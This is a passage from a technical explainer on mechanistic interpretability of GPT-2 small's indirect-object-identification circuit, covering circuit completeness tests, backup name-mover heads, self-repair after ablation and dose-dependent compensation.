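The backup heads show that a circuit can perform a task well and still leave out heads that the model can fall back on. Wang and colleagues therefore set three criteria for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. $F(M)$ is the model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of heads $K$ also removed.

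A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

It is complete if the circuit and the model also respond alike to the same damage. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

It is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit heads whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that this score is large:

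$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model has two identical paths to the answer, and either is enough. A circuit with only the first path is faithful. But if an experimenter removes that path from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both paths is complete, and it is also minimal because each path becomes essential once the other is removed.

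The 26-head circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to test, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random sets or entire classes of heads gave only small incompleteness scores. A greedy search, which built sets one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. One of these sets combined name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with induction heads 5.5 and 5.8 and previous token head 2.2.

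After such a removal, the model and the circuit differ only in the parts outside the circuit, which are the other heads and the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't include them. These parts must therefore matter a great deal under some kinds of damage. The researchers could not interpret the sets, so they don't know what the circuit is missing.

In the minimality test, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, given a suitable choice of $K$. The circuit without its three name movers had a logit difference of 2.11. Removing six backup heads one after another lowered it to 0.81. Head 11.2 had the largest effect, at 0.42, followed by 10.10 and 10.6 at 0.23 each. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 had effects of 0.04 each, even with the other name movers and the negative heads already removed.

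The minimality score does not depend on the direction of a change. When the researchers removed head 9.6 after heads 9.9 and 10.0, the circuit's logit difference rose from 1.91 to 2.11. Under this test, that increase counts as evidence that 9.6 belongs in the circuit.

Faithfulness alone isn't enough to judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit from 13 heads, without any backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But when they removed the same random sets or whole classes of heads from the small circuit and the model, the model did much better. When they used greedy search to choose which heads to remove, the small and full circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

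### How firm the scores are

The figure of 87% depends on how the researchers measured it. They describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this a weaker test, because the remaining heads can still use connections outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that ablating individual connections instead raises the score, to a median well over 100%. A score that high is also a mismatch, since it means that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

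Other choices lowered the score, such as replacing outputs with those from another prompt instead of an average, or ablating heads at every position. The score also varied between prompts, with the middle half of results spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model well on average, but not on many individual sentences.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied a stricter test of minimality, which compares the effect of removing each connection with a reference distribution. The IOI circuit failed the test because removing a few of its connections had little effect.

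Later papers also use the word "completeness" for a different test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) removes the whole circuit at once and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{F(M\setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $F(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything ablated, and a perfect circuit scores 0. This test would probably not detect that a circuit is missing its backup heads. Removing an IOI circuit also removes the S-inhibition heads, and without them the backup heads would have little information about which name to copy. The score would be close to 0 whether or not the circuit included the backup heads. Wang and colleagues' version can reveal that they are missing because it also tests removing only the name movers.

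### Comparing a head's effect before and after

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) turned the search for backup heads into a general method. The researcher chooses a set $S$ of main heads, here the three name movers. The method then ablates each remaining head $u$, first with the main heads present and then with them removed, and measures how much the effect of ablating $u$ grows.

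Let $z_A$ be the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary when the heads in set $A$ are ablated. The two effects of head $u$ are

$$\delta_u = z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u\mid S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

Each effect is a list with one number per token. To summarise its size, Gong and colleagues use the variance of these numbers, weighted by the probability $p_t$ that the undamaged model gives to each token $t$, and average it over the prompts:

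$$\mathcal{E}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_t\,(\delta_t - \bar\delta)^2\Big], \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_t p_t\,\delta_t$$

The score of a head is the growth in this quantity:

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

If ablating a head lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.5 by 1 and changes nothing else, the weighted mean change is 0.5 and the effect has size 0.25. If the ablation lowers every logit by 1, the size is 0, which is correct because the probabilities don't change. A head whose effect grows from 0.02 to 0.10 scores 0.08, while a head with an effect of 0.30 in both conditions scores 0, even if it is important.

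The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works when a researcher can't say in advance which token a backup head should favour. GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads, excluding the name movers, and scoring them takes 283 passes over the prompts, plus one with the undamaged model.

### Why a normal run can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues support the comparison with a constructed example. Suppose a model's logits are

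$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is a vector that raises "Mary". The value of $q$ is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. The backup head's activation $b$ is 1 normally and 0 under ablation.

When the main heads are present, the bracket equals 1 for any value of $b$, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant head that doesn't appear in the formula. Any score based only on a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the undamaged model will therefore be the same for both heads if their activations are the same. But once the main heads are ablated, the bracket equals $b$, so ablating the backup removes the whole contribution $w$, while ablating the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

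*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds a related weakness in automatic searches that work by ablation. When either of two connections is enough on its own, greedy searches find only some such connections, and searches based on linear estimates find none.

Real backup heads are less hidden than the one in the formula. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the eight heads on Wang and colleagues' list together contribute 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation. The argument also covers only certain kinds of score, so it doesn't rule out finding backups from other information, such as where they attend.

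### The knockout repeated

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. This drop of 0.28 is 11%, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. Part of the difference comes from the lower starting point, since a drop of 0.28 from Wang and colleagues' 3.56 would be 8%. Gong and colleagues also used zero ablation instead of mean ablation, and one main sentence template instead of 15, with 96 prompts in each of four samples. The comparison can't show how much the ablation and the prompts each contribute.

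Removing the eight backup heads alone also had a small effect, 0.30. Removing all eleven heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their individual effects, 0.67. Each group can thus compensate for much of the loss of the other.

Direct logit attribution shows where the compensation came from:

| Heads | Contribution before | Contribution after removing the name movers |
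|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The eight backup heads gained 1.11 in total and the other 133 heads gained 1.16, so the backup heads account for only about half of the compensation among the attention heads. The other 133 include the two negative name movers, and much of their gain may come from those two opposing "Mary" less strongly.

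### How well the ranking finds the backups

Gong and colleagues treated the eight heads as the correct answers and scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head from the eight ranks above a randomly chosen head outside the eight, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

| What the ranking uses | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Undamaged | 0.603 |
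| AtP*, an estimate of that effect from gradients | Undamaged | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation of output size with the name movers | Undamaged | 0.93 |
| Attention from END to IO | Undamaged | 0.96 |
| Change in direct logit attribution | Both | 0.971 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how the effect is measured. When the researchers calculated AtP* in both and took the difference, its score rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

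The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates the advantage of conditional co-ablation over measurements on the undamaged model. AtP* was the best of the attribution scores, but two simpler measurements from ordinary runs did about as well as conditional co-ablation. One of them, attention to IO, requires the researcher to know what a name mover does. The other requires only a list of the name movers, which conditional co-ablation also needs.

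A high ROC-AUC also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked heads are all backup heads. Only four of the eight backup heads were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20. These misses may not all be errors, because the list of eight depends on an arbitrary cut-off and on a search that also removed the name movers.

To address this, Gong and colleagues built a second list using only attention, copying and direct logit attribution in the model with no heads ablated. The list had five heads, which were three of the original backups plus 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.444.

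The ranking could still reflect a general response to damage. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in how much removing them hurt task performance, how far it moved the output, and how deep in the model they were. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40, worse than the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. So the backup heads become more important specifically when the name movers are missing.

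Another experiment tested whether the top eight heads in the ranking do any of the repair. With the name movers removed, the researchers held these heads at their outputs from a normal run so they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Holding the eight heads with the highest output correlation caused a larger drop, 1.97, so this test can show that a group matters without establishing that it is the right group.

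### Adding the missing heads to a circuit

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads make a circuit more complete. They measured how much a circuit's logit difference falls when it loses the name movers, and compared this with the fall in the full model:

$$D(C) = \big|\,[F(M)-F(M\setminus S)] - [F(C)-F(C\setminus S)]\,\big|$$

A circuit without the backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave about 0.50. The circuit with the documented backups scored 0.30. These numbers aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 3.09, because Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, while Gong and colleagues tested only the removal of the three name movers.

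A low $D$ doesn't show that a method has found the right heads either. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were ablated gave the best $D$, 0.18, but only one of its top eight heads was a documented backup.

Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers plus the eight selected heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers plus the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, against 1.24 when the eight heads were chosen at random. This is only a modest improvement on chance, though they call it a close match. Across the whole output distribution, the selected heads matched the documented backups clearly better than random heads did.

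No published list of backup heads was available outside GPT-2. The researchers used induction heads instead of mover heads to test eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads in each model together with ten other heads, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences of random tokens. Removing the ten heads found with conditional co-ablation caused 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads in all eight models, and more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in five of them.

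The factor averaged 6.70 over the six families for conditional co-ablation and 6.86 for AtP*, which uses only the undamaged model. Conditional co-ablation's large advantage over AtP* on the IOI backups therefore did not carry over to this test.

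## Explaining why other heads compensate

GPT-2 small has other heads that can take over when its name movers are removed, which is odd because no one removes a model's heads in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero at each training step. A network that depended on one head for its answer would often fail during such training, so dropout should favour spare heads.

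### Compensation without dropout

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in the 32-layer Chinchilla-family model, which was trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers at random. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time at the final position and measured how this changed the direct effects of all later layers on the logit of the model's original top answer.

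In one example, "The Hydra Effect" ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

A toy model shows why these two responses are easy to confuse. Suppose an early component normally writes $u$ towards the answer, and an experimenter changes this to some other value $x$. A later component adds $f$, so the output is $x + f$. There are two simple ways to make the output independent of $x$:

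$$f = -x \quad\text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x = u\\ u & \text{if } x = 0\end{cases}\quad\text{(self-repair)}$$

The output is always 0 with erasure and always $u$ with self-repair, so ablating the early component (setting $x$ to 0) doesn't change the output in either case. In both cases, the ablation also raises the later component's contribution by $u$. With erasure, that contribution rises from $-u$, which counts against the answer, to 0, while with self-repair it rises from 0 to $u$, which counts towards the answer.

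In the real model, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit when a middle layer was ablated. For ablations at layer 23, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs. Later attention contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier.

McGrath and colleagues consider the dropout guess disproved. Their result shows that compensation doesn't need dropout, but dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2. They also ablated whole attention layers, a much larger change than removing one head. But Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single heads in the Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues describe as trained without dropout. Ablations can therefore still mislead experimenters who choose a model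 trained without dropout.

This leaves open why training would produce such an arrangement. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training may sometimes break a component, which would favor networks that still work without it.

### Heads that look elsewhere after the ablation

McDougall and colleagues asked which heads do the compensating in the IOI task, and how. They measured each later component's contribution to the logit difference before ablating the name movers ($x_c$) and afterwards ($y_c$). A component's share of the self-repair is its own change divided by the total change:

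$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

In the invented example used earlier for direct and total effects, replacing head A raised head B's contribution by 0.9 and head N's by 0.8, so B's share of the repair is 53% and N's is 47%. N counts as repairing the answer because its contribution rose, even though N still works against the answer.

In GPT-2 small, the two negative name movers together accounted for 39% of the compensation. The other 61% came from everything else downstream, including the backup heads, for which McDougall and colleagues give no separate figure. It is also unclear whether they ablated head 10.0, because they mention all three name movers in the text but only those in layer 9 in the caption to the results.

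Both groups of heads change where they attend, but in opposite directions:

| Heads | While the name movers write "Mary" | After the ablation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers | Attend more to "Mary" and lower its logit | Attend less to "Mary" | Less suppression |
| Backup name movers | Attend less to "Mary", whose logit they could raise | Attend more to "Mary" | More copying |

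Some of the evidence for this pattern comes from the model's weights. McDougall and colleagues took 141 names and calculated what a name mover would write after attending to each one. They then used that output as the query of a later head and ranked the attention scores of all 141 names. The copied name ranked near the top for the negative heads and near the bottom for the backup heads. This shows that name movers can reduce the backup heads' attention to a name, but the test doesn't measure how strongly they do so in a particular sentence.

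The researchers also tried to find out which part of the name movers' output has this effect. They changed the outputs of the name movers and of head 10.7, and passed the resulting change on to the later heads' queries, with or without its component in the "Mary" direction, the part that raises the logit of "Mary". Leaving that component out made little difference to most backup heads, so these heads must respond largely to something else. Even for the attention of 10.7, the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than the "Mary" direction. Nobody has identified what the rest represents.

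Rushing and Nanda suggest an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many heads can perform the same task. The earliest one performs it and may also leave a signal in the residual stream that stops later heads from repeating it. Ablating that head would remove the signal along with the copied name, so a later head would copy the name instead.

Some of their observations fit this idea. The backup heads also copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, those heads copied names. They also found that head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium weakens its own effect. The more of its output they added back into its input, the less it contributed to the right token.

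The hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression, which they didn't measure, that nothing compensates for previous token heads or induction heads. Later experiments by Gong and colleagues on eight models suggest that induction heads have some backup. The hypothesis also fits S-inhibition heads poorly, because they do one step of a longer process instead of improving a guess at the answer.

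If the backup heads do respond to such a signal, ablating a name mover removes both the head's own contribution and the signal that keeps the backup heads inactive. Path patching isolates the head's contribution by freezing the later heads.

### Normalisation and neurons that stop erasing

Some compensation needs no other head. Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. They used several Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, with up to a million tokens per model. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

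$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where both changes concern the correct next token and DE is the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For each head, they averaged this over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the correct logit rose when they removed a head that had directly increased it.

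Heads in the last layer of Pythia showed self-repair too. This was surprising, because Pythia runs the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after them. Only the final normalisation is left to respond. If $\sigma$ is its scale in the normal run and $\sigma'$ is its scale after the ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

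The first term is the same kind of error that affects direct logit attribution. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 1, and removing it makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82, so the ablation understates the head's contribution by 18%. The scale tends to shrink because a head that raises the correct logit often writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the whole vector.

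How often the scale shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation could shrink the scale so much that the correct logit went up. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest freezing the normalisation or using path patching.

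They estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but this is a rough figure. They capped the share at between 0% and 100% on every token, because the uncapped values were too extreme to average. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 1 and the self-repair is 0.5, a normalisation effect of 0.3 is 30% of the head's contribution but 60% of the self-repair.

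Normalisation can explain very little of the compensation in the IOI task, where the measure is the difference between two logits. In the TransformerLens example, removing head 9.9 should have left a logit difference of 0.57, but the model still had 2.92. Rescaling alone would have to multiply the remainder by about five, but Rushing and Nanda mention changes of only around 5% in the length of the residual stream when they ablated a head in the last layer.

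The late MLPs can also compensate for a removed head. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron, a single unit of an MLP, responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Negative name movers compensate in a similar way, by subtracting less when they have less to suppress.

They found this compensation concentrated in a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neuron responsible varied with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled, so the few strong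 neurons don't account for all of the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda doubt that incomplete self-repair much hinders the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and an important head still stands out even if an ablation shows only half its effect. The risk of missing a head is greater for heads near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit, and for narrow tasks like IOI where compensation can be almost complete.

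### Varying the strength of the signal

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes one: later components already push against the signal in a normal run, and they push less when an ablation removes it. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it measures the damaged model at only one signal strength. A component that switches on when the signal is lost could give the same reading as one that responds in proportion to the loss. The paper's experiments therefore changed the signal in steps.

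In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each prompt is paired with one that differs only in the fact it asserts, so that one statement is true and the other false. The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict.

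The dose is the strength of the signal in the core. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the core's activations on the two prompts, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the prompt itself. Setting the core to a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

The normal run has a dose of +1. The midpoint has a dose of 0, and the partner's value has a dose of −1. For an invented core neuron with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, $m$ is 4 and the doses are:

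| What the experimenter does to the core | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | +1 | +1 |
| Sets it to the average, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps in the partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Sets it to zero | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation in this example more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, rather than removing it. Mean ablation works well here because the average happens to lie at the midpoint of the pair. With real data, the average over many prompts can be far from a particular pair's midpoint. A resampled value gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement it came from.

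At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit contributes. They did this by giving the unit the value it has on the partner prompt, with the partner's core at the same dose, and recording how much of the lead for the right verdict disappeared. The contribution $E$ is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They found that it roughly follows a straight line:

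$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, while a unit with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

One neuron in Qwen's layer 27 has an own value of −1.79 and a $\gamma$ of −1.16. For the normal run, the formula gives a contribution of −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95, close to the measured −2.86 on true statements and −2.88 on false ones. At a dose of 0 the contribution is −1.79, and at −1 it is −1.79 + 1.16 = −0.63. An experimenter who neutralised the core would see the contribution rise by 1.16 and might conclude that the neuron was compensating, even though its contribution would still count against the right verdict, only less strongly.

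Other counterweights do change sign. A neuron in Llama's layer 23 has an own value of −0.015 and a $\gamma$ of −0.032, so its contribution goes from −0.047 in the normal run to +0.017 at a dose of −1.

Of the 81 units downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers chose the units because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other units. The four models showed the same kind of response before instruction tuning.

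The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines missed these new measurements by a median of 9% of a unit's range. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than the lines did, so the data support a smooth response more than an exactly straight one. Beyond −1 the response levels off and the formula no longer applies.

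*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, in the three units the researchers checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because the two experiments change the stream differently. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's useful output, which tends to shorten the vector. Swapping in a partner's value, as in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, replaces one signal with another and need not shorten it. The tasks, models and units of measurement also differ, and the researchers accept that normalisation matters when an experimenter deletes a component. Normalisation can't explain the Llama neuron, though, because rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number and so can't change its sign.

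### The dose law in the IOI circuit

The researchers also tested the law on GPT-2 small. They took pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged, used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, and measured 300 pairs at each dose. Ten heads of interest lie in layers 10 and 11, where a change to the core can reach them:

| Head | Class | Slope $\gamma$ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
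| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not in Wang and colleagues' circuit | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

The seven heads that follow the law are all counterweights. The paper calls head 11.6 a backup head, though Wang and colleagues did not list it as one. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as expected, since it suppresses whatever the name movers promote.

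Head 11.10's response was curved, and the researchers traced this to head 10.7, which also responds to the name movers and passes its response on to 11.10. When they controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled.

The weights are consistent with McDougall and colleagues' account of how the influence travels. Later heads whose query weights better matched what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82 over the ten heads. Key and value weights showed no such relation.

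The test also shows that a standard ablation can affect two heads quite differently. Mean ablation of the two name movers gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs at head 9.6, compared with 8% at head 9.9. Swapping in values at a chosen dose avoids this.

### Dormant backup or standing counterweight

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that the reported backup in the IOI task is the release of a coupling already active in the normal model. Wang and colleagues described the backup heads as not normally moving the IO name to the output, but in Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backup heads together already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the knockout.

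A head can help the answer in a normal run and still be a counterweight, because that label depends only on the slope $\gamma$. For example, a head with an own value of 0.12 and a $\gamma$ of −0.04 would contribute 0.08 in a normal run and 0.12 at a dose of 0. The backup heads' small contribution before the knockout therefore fits the dose law. It rules out only the idea that these heads do nothing before the knockout, and it doesn't show that the law explains the whole rise in their contribution afterward.

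The slopes seem too small to fully explain the compensation. Those of the six backup heads in the table sum to −0.26, so lowering the dose from +1 to 0 should raise their combined contribution by about 0.26. Gong and colleagues found a rise of 1.11 for all eight backup heads. The other two, 9.0 and 9.7, can't account for the difference. They run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0, so ablating the name movers can't change their outputs. The comparison is rough, because Gong and colleagues also removed head 10.0 and measured direct contributions, but the gap is large.

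Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are the hardest for the law to explain. They resemble the name movers more closely than most of the backup heads, yet their slopes are indistinguishable from zero. This result is tentative, because all ten heads pass the test with a second measurement method.

The design of the test may explain the small slopes. Exchanging the names changes which name the core writes, but leaves unchanged anything the core writes on both prompts. If the name movers write a general signal that a name has been copied, that signal is present at every dose, but deleting the heads removes it. This would fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that most backup heads respond to something other than the "Mary" direction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* says that its results don't rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the normal run and becomes active only under ablation.

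The two accounts agree about the negative name movers, and a rise in these heads' contribution after an ablation is not evidence that they have taken over the task. A better test for the backup heads would be to weaken the name movers' entire output, including the part common to both prompts, in steps and measure whether the backup heads respond gradually or only past some threshold.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes such an experiment on Pythia-410M heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As the researchers removed ten of these heads one at a time, the total backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. They then restored the heads and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. At least in this model, the backup response seems to depend on changes that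 reach the backup heads through other components, so an experimenter who patches only the direct connection could miss it.

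## Checking the explanation on changed prompts

If GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" by avoiding the name that occurs twice, it should make more errors when a prompt repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause in which John gives her something. Any extra sentence might affect the model's predictions, so they also built a control set in which the added sentence repeats the subject instead.

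| Prompts | Logit difference | Mean probability of IO | Share of prompts where S scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Adding a sentence about the subject, as a control, caused no drop, so the drop comes from repeating IO. The S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated subject, attended to the second "Mary" as well as to S2.

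But the model makes fewer mistakes than a simple version of the explanation predicts. If it only discarded repeated names, it would have no name left here and would have to pick between the two at random. It still ranked IO above the other name on 76.6% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues did not work out how, and they acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

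### A circuit that does better than the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the 26-head circuit on prompts of this kind. One set mentions the indirect object twice, by adding "Mary was happy" after the opening clause. Another mentions it three times, by also adding "Mary sat on a bench". Each set had 200 prompts, and they mean-ablated the paths outside the circuit. The table gives the logit differences, and the last column covers larger circuits they built afterwards.

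| Mentions of IO | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens with each extra mention, but the original circuit's preference hardly does. With three mentions, the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the model's, so the circuit no longer describes what the model does, even though it still gives the right answer.

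The ablation causes this. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2. This loses little on ordinary prompts, because only S2 repeats a name. When "Mary" also occurs twice, the same heads in the full model detect the repetition at her second mention, which Nainani and colleagues call IO2. In the isolated circuit, the ablation replaces these heads' output at IO2 with an average. This leaves only S2 marked as a repeat, so the S-inhibition heads always turn the name movers away from "John". Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 hacking.

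They traced it by comparing each head's attention in the circuit and in the full model on 50 prompts. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between S2 and IO2 in the full model, but in the circuit it attends to S2 more than twice as much. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 also favour the subject only in the circuit. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to S2 even in the full model, which may be why the model still gets many of these prompts right.

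When a prompt repeats "Mary", the name movers in the isolated circuit attend almost as they do on ordinary prompts, but in the full model their attention changes noticeably. An experimenter who looked only at the circuit would conclude that the repetition doesn't affect these heads.

### How the full model handles two repeated names

To find out what the circuit was missing, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the ablated paths. The circuit came closest to matching the model when they restored the ten connections from IO2 to the duplicate token and previous token heads. Prompts with three mentions required 20 connections, the same ten for IO2 and ten more for the third mention. Restoring paths from the first mention of "Mary" made little difference, and restoring paths from other words made the match worse.

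They also repeated the path patching search, working backwards from the logits. It pointed to the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no other head had a large enough direct effect to count as a new name mover. The larger circuits therefore reuse all 26 heads. By their count, the original circuit has 110 connections, and the larger ones have 120 and 130.

The path patching is better evidence for this reuse than the 92% and 85% overlap in connections. The researchers started with the original circuit and only added to it, so the overlap follows from their method. The larger circuits also reach only 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, so they still lack something that helps the model favour "Mary".

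When both names are marked as repeats, the model also needs some way to choose between them. Nainani and colleagues found that the model and the two-mention circuit do better when IO comes first in the prompt. They suggest that previous token head 2.2 causes this, because it attends more to whichever name came first. Their evidence is mainly that attention pattern, and they left a fuller study to later work.

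On ordinary prompts, the original circuit reached 90% of the model's logit difference. It could have done so either by working out which name is repeated or because the experimenter's choice of positions had already singled out the subject. Testing more sentences from the ordinary IOI templates wouldn't help tell these apart, because every template has the same single repetition. A useful check needs prompts that should cause trouble if the explanation is right, and it should compare the circuit's output with the model's, including the model's mistakes.

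### Errors on ordinary prompts

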